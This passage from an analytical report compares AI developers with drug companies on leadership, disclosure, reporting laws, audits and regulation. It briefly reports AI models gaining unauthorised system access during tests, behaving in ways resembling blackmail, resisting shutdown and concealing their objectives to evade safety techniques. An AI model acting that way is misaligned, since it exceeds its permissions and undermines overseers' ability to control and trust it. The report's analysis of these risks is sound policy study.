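The grades also partly measure whether a company shares the institute's concerns. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a public statement about superintelligence from October 2025. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They may be more open, or the panel may have had more evidence in their favour. The institute thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

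Differences in the transparency scores may reflect who a company's customers are rather than who leads it. The three highest scores went to IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which mainly sell to businesses. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, is a former researcher with a doctorate, and Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of AI21's two chief executives. Writer's May Habib is not a scientist, but her company scored far above Anthropic. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers that sell to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for openness about data, computing power and other resources. Corporate customers may insist on this information. Amodei himself said Anthropic was careful partly because it sells to businesses.

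Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, and more. But although it prepared its own report for the 2024 edition, it did not do so for 2025, so Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves. Mistral did not prepare a report for 2025 either.

Changes over time are even harder to attribute to a leader's training. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 and OpenAI from second to fifth, although Zuckerberg and Altman were in charge in both years. Mistral's score fell by 37 points from one edition to the next while the same scientist led it. Wan and colleagues made the criteria stricter in 2025, which explains some of the fall in scores but not the changes in rank. In the safety index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

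Stanford HAI, which also published the transparency results, concluded that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company prioritizes it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Leaders could therefore influence openness, but the same leader can evidently change priorities within a year or two.

### How much could be chance?

Suppose an index ranks seven developers, of which scientists lead three, and those three take the top three places. If leaders' training made no difference, the three companies would be equally likely to occupy any three places. The number of possible sets of three places is

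(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35,

and only one of those sets is the top three. Chance alone would therefore produce this result 1 time in 35, or 2.9% of the time.

If rankings were random, the three companies led by scientists would take the top three places 2.9% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. However, a researcher who would have found it just as striking to see them in the bottom three should double the figure to 5.7%. With only three such companies among seven, no ranking could pass this two-sided test.

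The result is also fragile, because reclassifying one leader could raise the odds of it arising by chance from 1 in 35 to about 1 in 5. If the chief executive of the seventh-placed company also turned out to have a doctorate, scientists would lead the companies in first, second, third and seventh place. Seven of the 35 possible sets of four places have an average at least as good as that. If instead the first-placed company's leader turned out not to be a scientist, the scientist-led companies would be second and third, and four of the 21 possible pairs of places are at least as good.

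The real safety grades are less favourable to scientists than this example. If Hassabis is counted as Google's leader, scientist-led companies came first, third, fifth and ninth out of nine. A random ordering would place them at least that well 46 times in 126, or 37% of the time. If Pichai is counted instead, they came first, fifth and ninth, so their average place was fifth, the middle of the ranking. Counting Hassabis but leaving out Mistral, which the December 2025 edition did not cover, lowers the probability of doing at least that well by chance to 1 in 8. The choice of which companies to include can therefore considerably strengthen or weaken the apparent support for Amodei's claim.

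These calculations also wrongly treat the companies as independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so some of what the two companies have in common may date from when they worked together. The nine companies therefore provide even less information than nine independent ones would.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, which is led by a scientist, and OpenAI, which is not, have since taken much the same position. Both say they support the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time.

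Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it money. In April it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It also refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Losing customers over a refusal is better evidence of a company's values than a speech. But the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". When asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used its system.

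OpenAI, whose chief executive is not a scientist, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It explained the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

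These are the clearest examples of an AI developer halting work because of a danger, and they count against the idea that only scientists will do so. But like product recalls, they are ambiguous, because a company may pause often either because it is careful or because it has a lot of accidents. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI's staff first noticed the model's internet access, and how many similar problems other developers found without stopping. It also matters who made the decision, because if a head of safety can block a release, the chief executive's training may matter less than the authority he gives her. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers.

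Anthropic publishes long risk reports on its models, and critics have found faults in them. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. After seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

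Anthropic let METR see the data and publish a critical conclusion, which a secretive company would not have done. But it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publication could help other developers go faster. This reason resembles Verrecchia's proprietary cost, although Anthropic presented it as a safety concern. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the motive was safety or competition, because withholding the details would both slow dangerous research elsewhere and protect Anthropic's lead.

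Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not adopt METR's account of what had already happened.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitments. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute according to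 Fortune (2025). Tegmark's institute had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier, but that ranking is consistent with the criticism because Anthropic received only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

Anthropic generally answers such criticism by saying that pausing alone would not make the world safer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Later in November, when Axios reported that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI feared their strongest models were too unsafe to release, Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This statement is much weaker than the commitment Anthropic dropped in February.

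### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 out of more than 250, or about 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

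The length of a risk section alone is a poor measure of candour. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, although its machines are not considered nearly as dangerous as Anthropic's models. Meta, then called Facebook, filed its prospectus in 2012, when risk sections were generally shorter. Anthropic also had more to explain, including a legal fight with the Pentagon and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. Its lawyers had good reason to be thorough, because the 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, and a company can be liable for leaving something important out of a prospectus even by honest mistake.

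The disclosure's details are more impressive than its length. Investors accused BioVie of describing an existing problem as only a possibility, but Anthropic listed incidents that had already happened. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

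Anthropic also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also said its most capable models could give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around its safeguards. Most of this is of little use to a competitor, but a nervous customer or regulator might use it.

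Anthropic's prospectus is more guarded about the largest risk. The company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read only that sentence would not guess that Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business.

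Anthropic's filing warned that "we may not identify a significant acceleration" in progress until after it had occurred (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). Ten days after the filing, METR published its estimate that progress had already doubled in speed. This does not show that Anthropic misled anyone, since it amended the filing soon afterwards and disagreed about how much the existing evidence proved. As in the BioVie case, how to judge the warning depends on what the company knew at the time.

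Alphabet and Meta, both listed for years, warned in their annual reports for 2024 that AI could produce harmful or inaccurate content, infringe copyright and bring lawsuits or new regulation. These are mostly familiar commercial and legal risks. But both companies make most of their money from advertising, and AI was one of many subjects their reports had to cover. An annual report also tends to be shorter than a first prospectus. The contrast with Anthropic may therefore reflect what the companies sell and which document they were writing, as well as who leads them.

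A prospectus from OpenAI would allow a much fairer comparison. OpenAI has similar products with similar dangers and would be writing under the same rules at about the same time, but its chief executive is not a scientist. A researcher could check whether its prospectus lists incidents as specifically as Anthropic's does.

Even a very candid prospectus is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers what could go wrong for shareholders but little of what could go wrong for everyone else. He wants AI companies to produce a second document for the public. We might expect scientists who followed Merton's norms to write one before a law required it. Anthropic's risk reports partly meet that need, but one of them is the report METR criticized.

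### Did the worry come before the company?

Leaders' fears about AI may explain their conduct better than their training does. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, shows that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had such fears before the company was founded in 2021. In October 2013, when he was not working in the technology industry, he discussed the dangers of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and worried that companies would neglect it in a race to build the technology first. Alexander uses this record to argue that the warnings are not a marketing ploy, and it is equally good evidence that Anthropic did not create Amodei's beliefs.

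People can hold such beliefs without scientific training. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and soon afterwards gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. A panel from the institute later gave Musk's own company a failing grade.

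Training isn't enough to produce them either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about its dangers, while LeCun runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, so many of their colleagues with similar training put the chance lower. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most extreme risks and sometimes dismiss them.

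The table roughly compares the nine companies by sorting them on both traits. A company has an early warner if one of its founders was publicly concerned about extreme risks from AI before the company began. For Google DeepMind, the clearest example is co-founder Shane Legg, who discussed the dangers in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Founders of the Chinese companies may have given early warnings in Chinese that are not well known elsewhere.

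| | Early warner among the founders | No well-known early warner |
|---|---|---|
| Led by a scientist | Anthropic (2.66), Google DeepMind (2.01) | Z.ai (0.88), Mistral (0.33) |
| Led by someone else | OpenAI (2.28), xAI (0.65) | Meta (1.32), Alibaba (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) |

Companies with an early warner have an average safety grade of 1.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest, and took the top three places. A random ranking would favour them at least this much about 1 time in 18. In the same test for scientific training, the figure was more than 1 in 3. The grades therefore fit leaders' beliefs better than their training, although xAI is a clear exception.

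This evidence is suggestive at best. The table's categories were chosen after the grades were known, which makes a pattern easier to find. The index also rewards companies for taking extreme risks seriously, so a link between its grades and founders' beliefs is partly built in. The companies with early warners are all American or British in origin, while four of the five others are Chinese or French, so country of origin could also explain the pattern.

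The order of events does not entirely rule out scientific training as an influence either. Amodei finished his doctorate in 2011, two years before the discussion that Alexander cites, so his training may have helped to produce his fears. If so, his training could have affected the company through those fears, and they would not be a complete alternative to the scientific explanation.

Fear of a technology can also make a leader hurry. According to VandeHei, Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped persuade the US government to build an atomic bomb and then tried to restrain its use. A leader who expects a reckless rival to build a dangerous technology anyway has a reason to build it first. That would explain why Anthropic both warns about the speed of progress and refuses to slow down alone. A board therefore could not assume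 that a chief executive who worries about a technology will be cautious in developing it.

No frontier developer appears to have replaced a scientist chief executive with a non-scientist for long enough to study the effect. Anthropic may eventually provide a test. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over after that. If the trust then appointed a scientist who did not share the founders' fears, and Anthropic became less careful, that would suggest the founders' beliefs had mattered more than their scientific training.

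## What does the drug industry evidence imply for governing frontier AI developers?

The drug studies are a better guide to how companies respond to incentives than to who should run them. Kao found that drug companies reported fewer trials when they faced more competition. That result should carry over to AI, because it depends only on having rivals who can learn from what a company discloses. The link between chief executives' shareholdings and slower recalls should carry over too, as long as AI executives can lose a lot of money by announcing bad news. Any effect of scientific training is less certain to carry over, because it depends on how much freedom leaders have and who checks their work, and both differ between the two industries.

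Drug companies also have a commercial reason to be careful that AI developers may lack. A dangerous drug injures the patients who take it, and their doctors can prescribe something else. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the victims are not the developer's customers, so the developer may lose little business. Predictions based on drug companies' record could therefore overstate how safe AI developers would be under the same rules.

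### Which of the drug industry's checks do AI developers face?

| Check on drug firms | Nearest equivalent for AI developers, December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review before the first human trial | None | A required review before risky training or tests |
| FDA approval before sale | Government reviews of some models before release | A legal standard that a model must meet |
| Standard trial phases | Each company's own safety tests | Common tests chosen in advance |
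| Public registry of trials | Company reports on new models | A list of every planned test and its result |
| Recall records | Incident reports to California officials | A public record of when the company found the fault |

An American drug company must send the FDA its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. AI developers have no such duty, although some of their worst incidents have happened during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

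The US government has improvised something like approval before sale. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic got the government's approval before widely releasing their latest models that summer. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models briefly, and OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). But AI developers have to guess what will satisfy officials, whereas drug companies know roughly what evidence the FDA will want because the law sets a standard.

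The lack of a registry harms honest developers as well as the public. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, use drug trials to illustrate a model of someone who publishes one test, then may run more in private and publish only the helpful results. Suppose a published test leaves outsiders thinking there is an even chance that an AI model is safe. They also think there is a 60% chance that the developer ran a second, conclusive test, which it would publish only if the model passed. If no second result appears, the chance that the model is safe falls to

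(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

A developer that never ran a second test still loses credibility, because outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding results. Dai and colleagues show that this problem disappears when outsiders know the maximum number of extra tests the developer could have run, because publishing that many results proves that none are missing. A public list of planned tests could serve much the same purpose.

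Recalls work differently in AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic's forced withdrawal showed, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. For developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which let people download many of their models, the decision to release therefore matters more than the speed of any later response.

### Does a leader's character matter more when rules are weak?

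Leaders' backgrounds seem to matter more when fewer people are checking. Ma and colleagues found that, among Chinese firms, former academics made less than half as much difference to voluntary reporting at firms with a Big Four auditor as at other firms. He and Hirshleifer found that American chief executives with doctorates differed more from their peers after state laws gave them greater freedom from shareholders. Neither result concerns safety, but if the pattern holds, a leader's background matters more at an AI company than at a drug company, because AI companies face less outside checking.

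But weak rules give a reckless leader as much freedom as a careful one, and make it harder to tell them apart. The FDA asks a device maker when it learned of a defect, whereas at an AI developer, the staff may be the only people who know when a model first misbehaved. A government that relied on AI leaders' good character would therefore have little evidence of it.

### Who sits on the board?

Nobody has tested whether scientist directors make drug firms safer. The closest evidence is that medical companies with women on the board recalled dangerous products sooner, and that biotechnology companies with more specialists on the board disclosed less about early-stage drugs.

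Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors. The objection is that this power is narrow, because directors depend on executives for much of what they know. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its business and can remove them. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, a foundation committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they would largely have been supervising themselves.

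A board's legal powers may not be enough to withstand opposition from staff and investors, as OpenAI showed in November 2023. Its nonprofit board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and its members included a distinguished scientist, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, threatened to leave. Sutskever joined them in calling for Altman's return, and Altman was back within five days.

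### What do executives lose by stopping?

Chief executives who owned more of their company recalled faulty medical devices later, and the sums at stake in AI are much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A 1% stake at that valuation would be worth $14 billion, and an executive who held it would lose $700 million if announcing a pause lowered the company's value by 5%.

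Leaders of both companies have limited how much they personally stand to gain. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge should weaken the desire for personal riches, but someone who wants to give billions to good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

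Altman's case suggests that changing one person's pay is not enough. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, and some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Other executives and employees own shares, and the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private means that its shares are not priced on the stock market every day, but the company still has to please its investors.

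A company could make executives keep their shares for several years after they leave, and cancel some of the shares if an executive turned out to have hidden a danger. Listed American companies must already recover bonuses based on accounts they later had to correct. Extending this to safety would be harder because there is no agreed way to report on safety as there is for finances. Paying a bonus for having few incidents would be worse than doing nothing, since the easiest way to earn it would be to stop reporting incidents.

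### Reporting laws

Sponsors posted only 41% of clinical trial results on time under a US law whose fines the FDA had never imposed. Three newer sets of rules require AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Rules | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
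| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties began in August 2025, and powers to fine in August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws place their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws and another in Illinois.

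The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still comply with the act and show their compliance in some other way.

Penalties are the weak point in the American laws. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and far less for the largest developers. The maximum European fine is high enough to matter, but the FDA's record shows that a regulator may never use such a power.

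The laws may also leave useful warnings unreported. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a case where a model entered another company's computers during a test but hurt nobody. Drug regulators learn a lot from reports of less serious harm, because a cluster of mild liver problems can reveal that a drug is dangerous before anyone dies.

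State AI laws also face federal opposition. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, an executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge. The Justice Department then created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. If the task force succeeds before Congress passes a replacement, American developers could be released from some of their few binding duties.

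### Outside audits

Merck withdrew Vioxx about a week after an outside board with access to the data recommended stopping a trial. The nearest arrangement in AI is the White House accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino lists its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and have an independent board committee receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

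Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to dates for the accord, which had none until December. By December 31 they are to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 they are to set minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

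The accord remains voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord covers five of the nine developers the Future of Life Institute graded, but not Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

An auditor may hesitate to upset the company that chooses and pays it, and may be unable to tell anyone else about the problems it finds. In the BioVie case, investors alleged that an outside auditor had found probable data problems while the company was still describing such problems as only a possibility. The board monitoring the Vioxx trial was more effective because it saw the results as they came in and its recommendation was hard to ignore. An auditor of an AI developer would need similar access and a right to report serious findings to the government or the public.

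Amodei has proposed something closer to this. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in September he called for companies to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who works inside the company can learn of a dangerous test before it happens, but someone who spends every day with a company's staff may come to share their views.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

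More openness does not always make people safer, though reporting and audits are both based on the assumption that it does. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show this. A warning about a dangerous AI capability helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer is ahead.

In Ding's numerical example, a developer tests a model and has a 20% chance of finding proof of a dangerous capability. Such findings are more common in advanced projects, so a developer that finds proof has a 70% chance of having made a major advance, compared with 10% for one that doesn't. A developer with proof then decides whether to publish a warning, which proves the danger but isn't direct evidence of an advance.

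The rival decides whether to speed up its own research. Doing so is worth 10 units if the developer has made the advance and nothing if it hasn't. Speeding up costs the rival 3 units, plus another 3 for the extra risk once it knows the danger is real. If *m* is the chance that a developer that publishes a warning has made the advance, the rival gains from speeding up when

10*m* > 6, or *m* > 60%.

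The developer expects this. Let *b* be what it gains from a warning, *k* the cost of preparing one, *x* the chance that the rival speeds up in response, and *K* the developer's loss if that happens. It publishes the warning if

*k* ≤ *b* − *Kx*.

An advanced developer has a lead to protect, so its *K* is 3, compared with 1 for the others, and it stays silent more often. If the rival ignored every warning, 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would want to speed up in response. If the rival always sped up after a warning, many advanced developers would stay silent, and speeding up might no longer be worthwhile. With moderate rewards for reporting, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings, at a rate that keeps *m* at exactly 60%.

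Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders can act on it. If the rival speeds up, the chance rises by 4 points. A warning therefore lowers the overall chance of an accident only if the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time.

Governments might want to reward developers for reporting, for example with money or legal protection. Ding also considers a confidential channel that the rival cannot see. This channel gives defenders less help, and each report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points. The table adds two cases, calculated from the same figures, in which a law requires developers to report every danger they find.

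| Arrangement | Dangers reported | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no reward | 4% | 11% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, reward of 1.7 units | 13% | 38% | −0.04 |
| Public warnings, reward of 3.25 units | 21% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, reward of 6.25 units | 38% | 100% | +0.08 |
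| Choice of public or confidential, reward of 3.25 units | 32% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Law requires public reports | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Law requires confidential reports | 100% | – | −0.40 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no reward for publishing them. The developer would also suffer in an accident, so it would have no reason to publish a warning that made one more likely. A small reward helps, but a large one does harm because it produces many warnings that all provoke the rival.

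The same example gives a rough idea of what a more caring leader could achieve. If the leader minds an accident twice as much and there is no reward, the developer reports about 7% of the dangers it finds, up from 4%. It still stays silent about most of them, mainly because the burden of preparing a warning usually outweighs what it would gain. A modest reward increases reporting more than doubling the leader's concern does.

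These numbers are invented, and the effects are small compared with the 3.6% chance of an accident when nobody can send a warning. Whether public or confidential reporting is better also depends on the figures. If defenders could prevent more harm than a rival would add by hurrying, a law requiring public reports would reduce the risk too. The model has only one rival, which has no other way to learn how advanced the developer is. In practice, researchers change jobs and companies publish test scores, so a rival may already know.

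Ding cites Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026 as an example of a warning with two audiences. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving cybersecurity specialists access to its models. We cannot tell from public records whether the warning affected OpenAI's plans. The evidence that developers react to news of a rival's progress is clearer. OpenAI said it had begun work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

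The case for confidential reports to a regulator is therefore strongest when the danger is urgent and the details would help competitors. California takes this approach with incident reports, which are exempt from its public records law. From 2027, the state is to publish an anonymized summary of these reports each year.

Secrecy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. While the FDA kept its rejection letters confidential, companies' press releases covered only 14% of the points in them. A regulator may also fail to act on a report, and outsiders cannot complain if they have never seen it. As a compromise, developers could report to a regulator at once and publish the details after defenders have had time to respond. That would also give researchers the dates they need to compare how quickly different leaders act.

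### What Amodei, Hassabis and Altman proposed

In the summer of 2026, all three chief executives called for outside testing, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes. Each used a different existing regulator as a model.

| | Amodei, Anthropic | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Altman, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The US aviation regulator | FINRA, through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
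| Who would set the rules? | The US government | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | A US-led international forum |
| Would testing be compulsory? | Yes, from the start | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Members would have to follow the forum's standards |
| How would it enforce them? | By blocking or reversing a release | By keeping models out of the US market, once testing was compulsory | By limiting access to models and markets |

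Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

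Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers share models with the new body up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and would eventually keep some of them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier.

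Altman proposed the forum in the Financial Times on July 1, arguing that it could protect against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant much more easily than a model in training. OpenAI had also published a plan for the United States in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator in that plan could not block a release, and most of what the system needs to work does not yet exist.

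The two scientists disagree about how much power the government should have, so their training does not seem to settle the question. All three men also have a commercial interest in the answer. Axios notes that their companies, unlike start-ups, already have the lawyers and security staff to handle a complicated system, and that critics fear rules that entrench the largest firms. Evidence from drug trials partly supports this worry, since large sponsors met their reporting duties far more often than small ones.

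David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects to any government approval of AI models. He said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects models to wait in line for testing while China goes ahead without the same limits. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a delay that long could make an AI model obsolete. A 30-day review like the one Hassabis proposes would do much less damage, but only if the testers had enough staff to finish on time.

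Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about the companies' proposals, arguing that governments and civil society must help set the standards and that someone must be able to enforce them.

### Should safety depend on who is in charge?

At Davos, Amodei credited scientists with taking responsibility for what they build, but his regulatory plan would test every frontier model regardless of who runs the company. In September he went further and said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, according to Bolt (2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). Altman similarly wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (Techmeme, *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards*).

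One reason for general rules is that the public is exposed to the risks from every developer, including the least careful. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. If one of them hired a leader who eliminated its risk, the chance would fall to 7.8%. A rule that halved the risk at all five would instead lower it to 4.9%.

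Drug regulation also shows that companies can change their conduct a great deal without changing the kind of people in charge. Companies posted results for 10% of the trials behind one group of approved drugs before the 2007 law, and for all of them afterwards. The law was not the only cause, but it is unlikely that drug companies suddenly acquired more principled leaders.

The reply is that rules come late. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good detailed laws. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. Until the rules are in place, someone inside the company has to decide whether to run a dangerous test or stop a training run. Even a well-designed regulator would not see most of these decisions.

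This is a good argument for caring about judgement inside AI companies, but a weaker one for choosing scientists as chief executives. If the New York Times report about OpenAI is right, people inside the company recognised the danger in time, but its executives did not listen. Some of the Theranos employees who raised the alarm had a similar experience. A scientist in charge might have listened more carefully, or might have been just as attached to the project.

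Rules can also help the people whose judgement matters. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the White House accord would have auditors report to a board committee as well as executives. A regulator could also require developers to record when an employee first reported a danger, who decided what to do about it and when they acted. This requirement would stay current longer than a list of tests, because it would apply to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing it.
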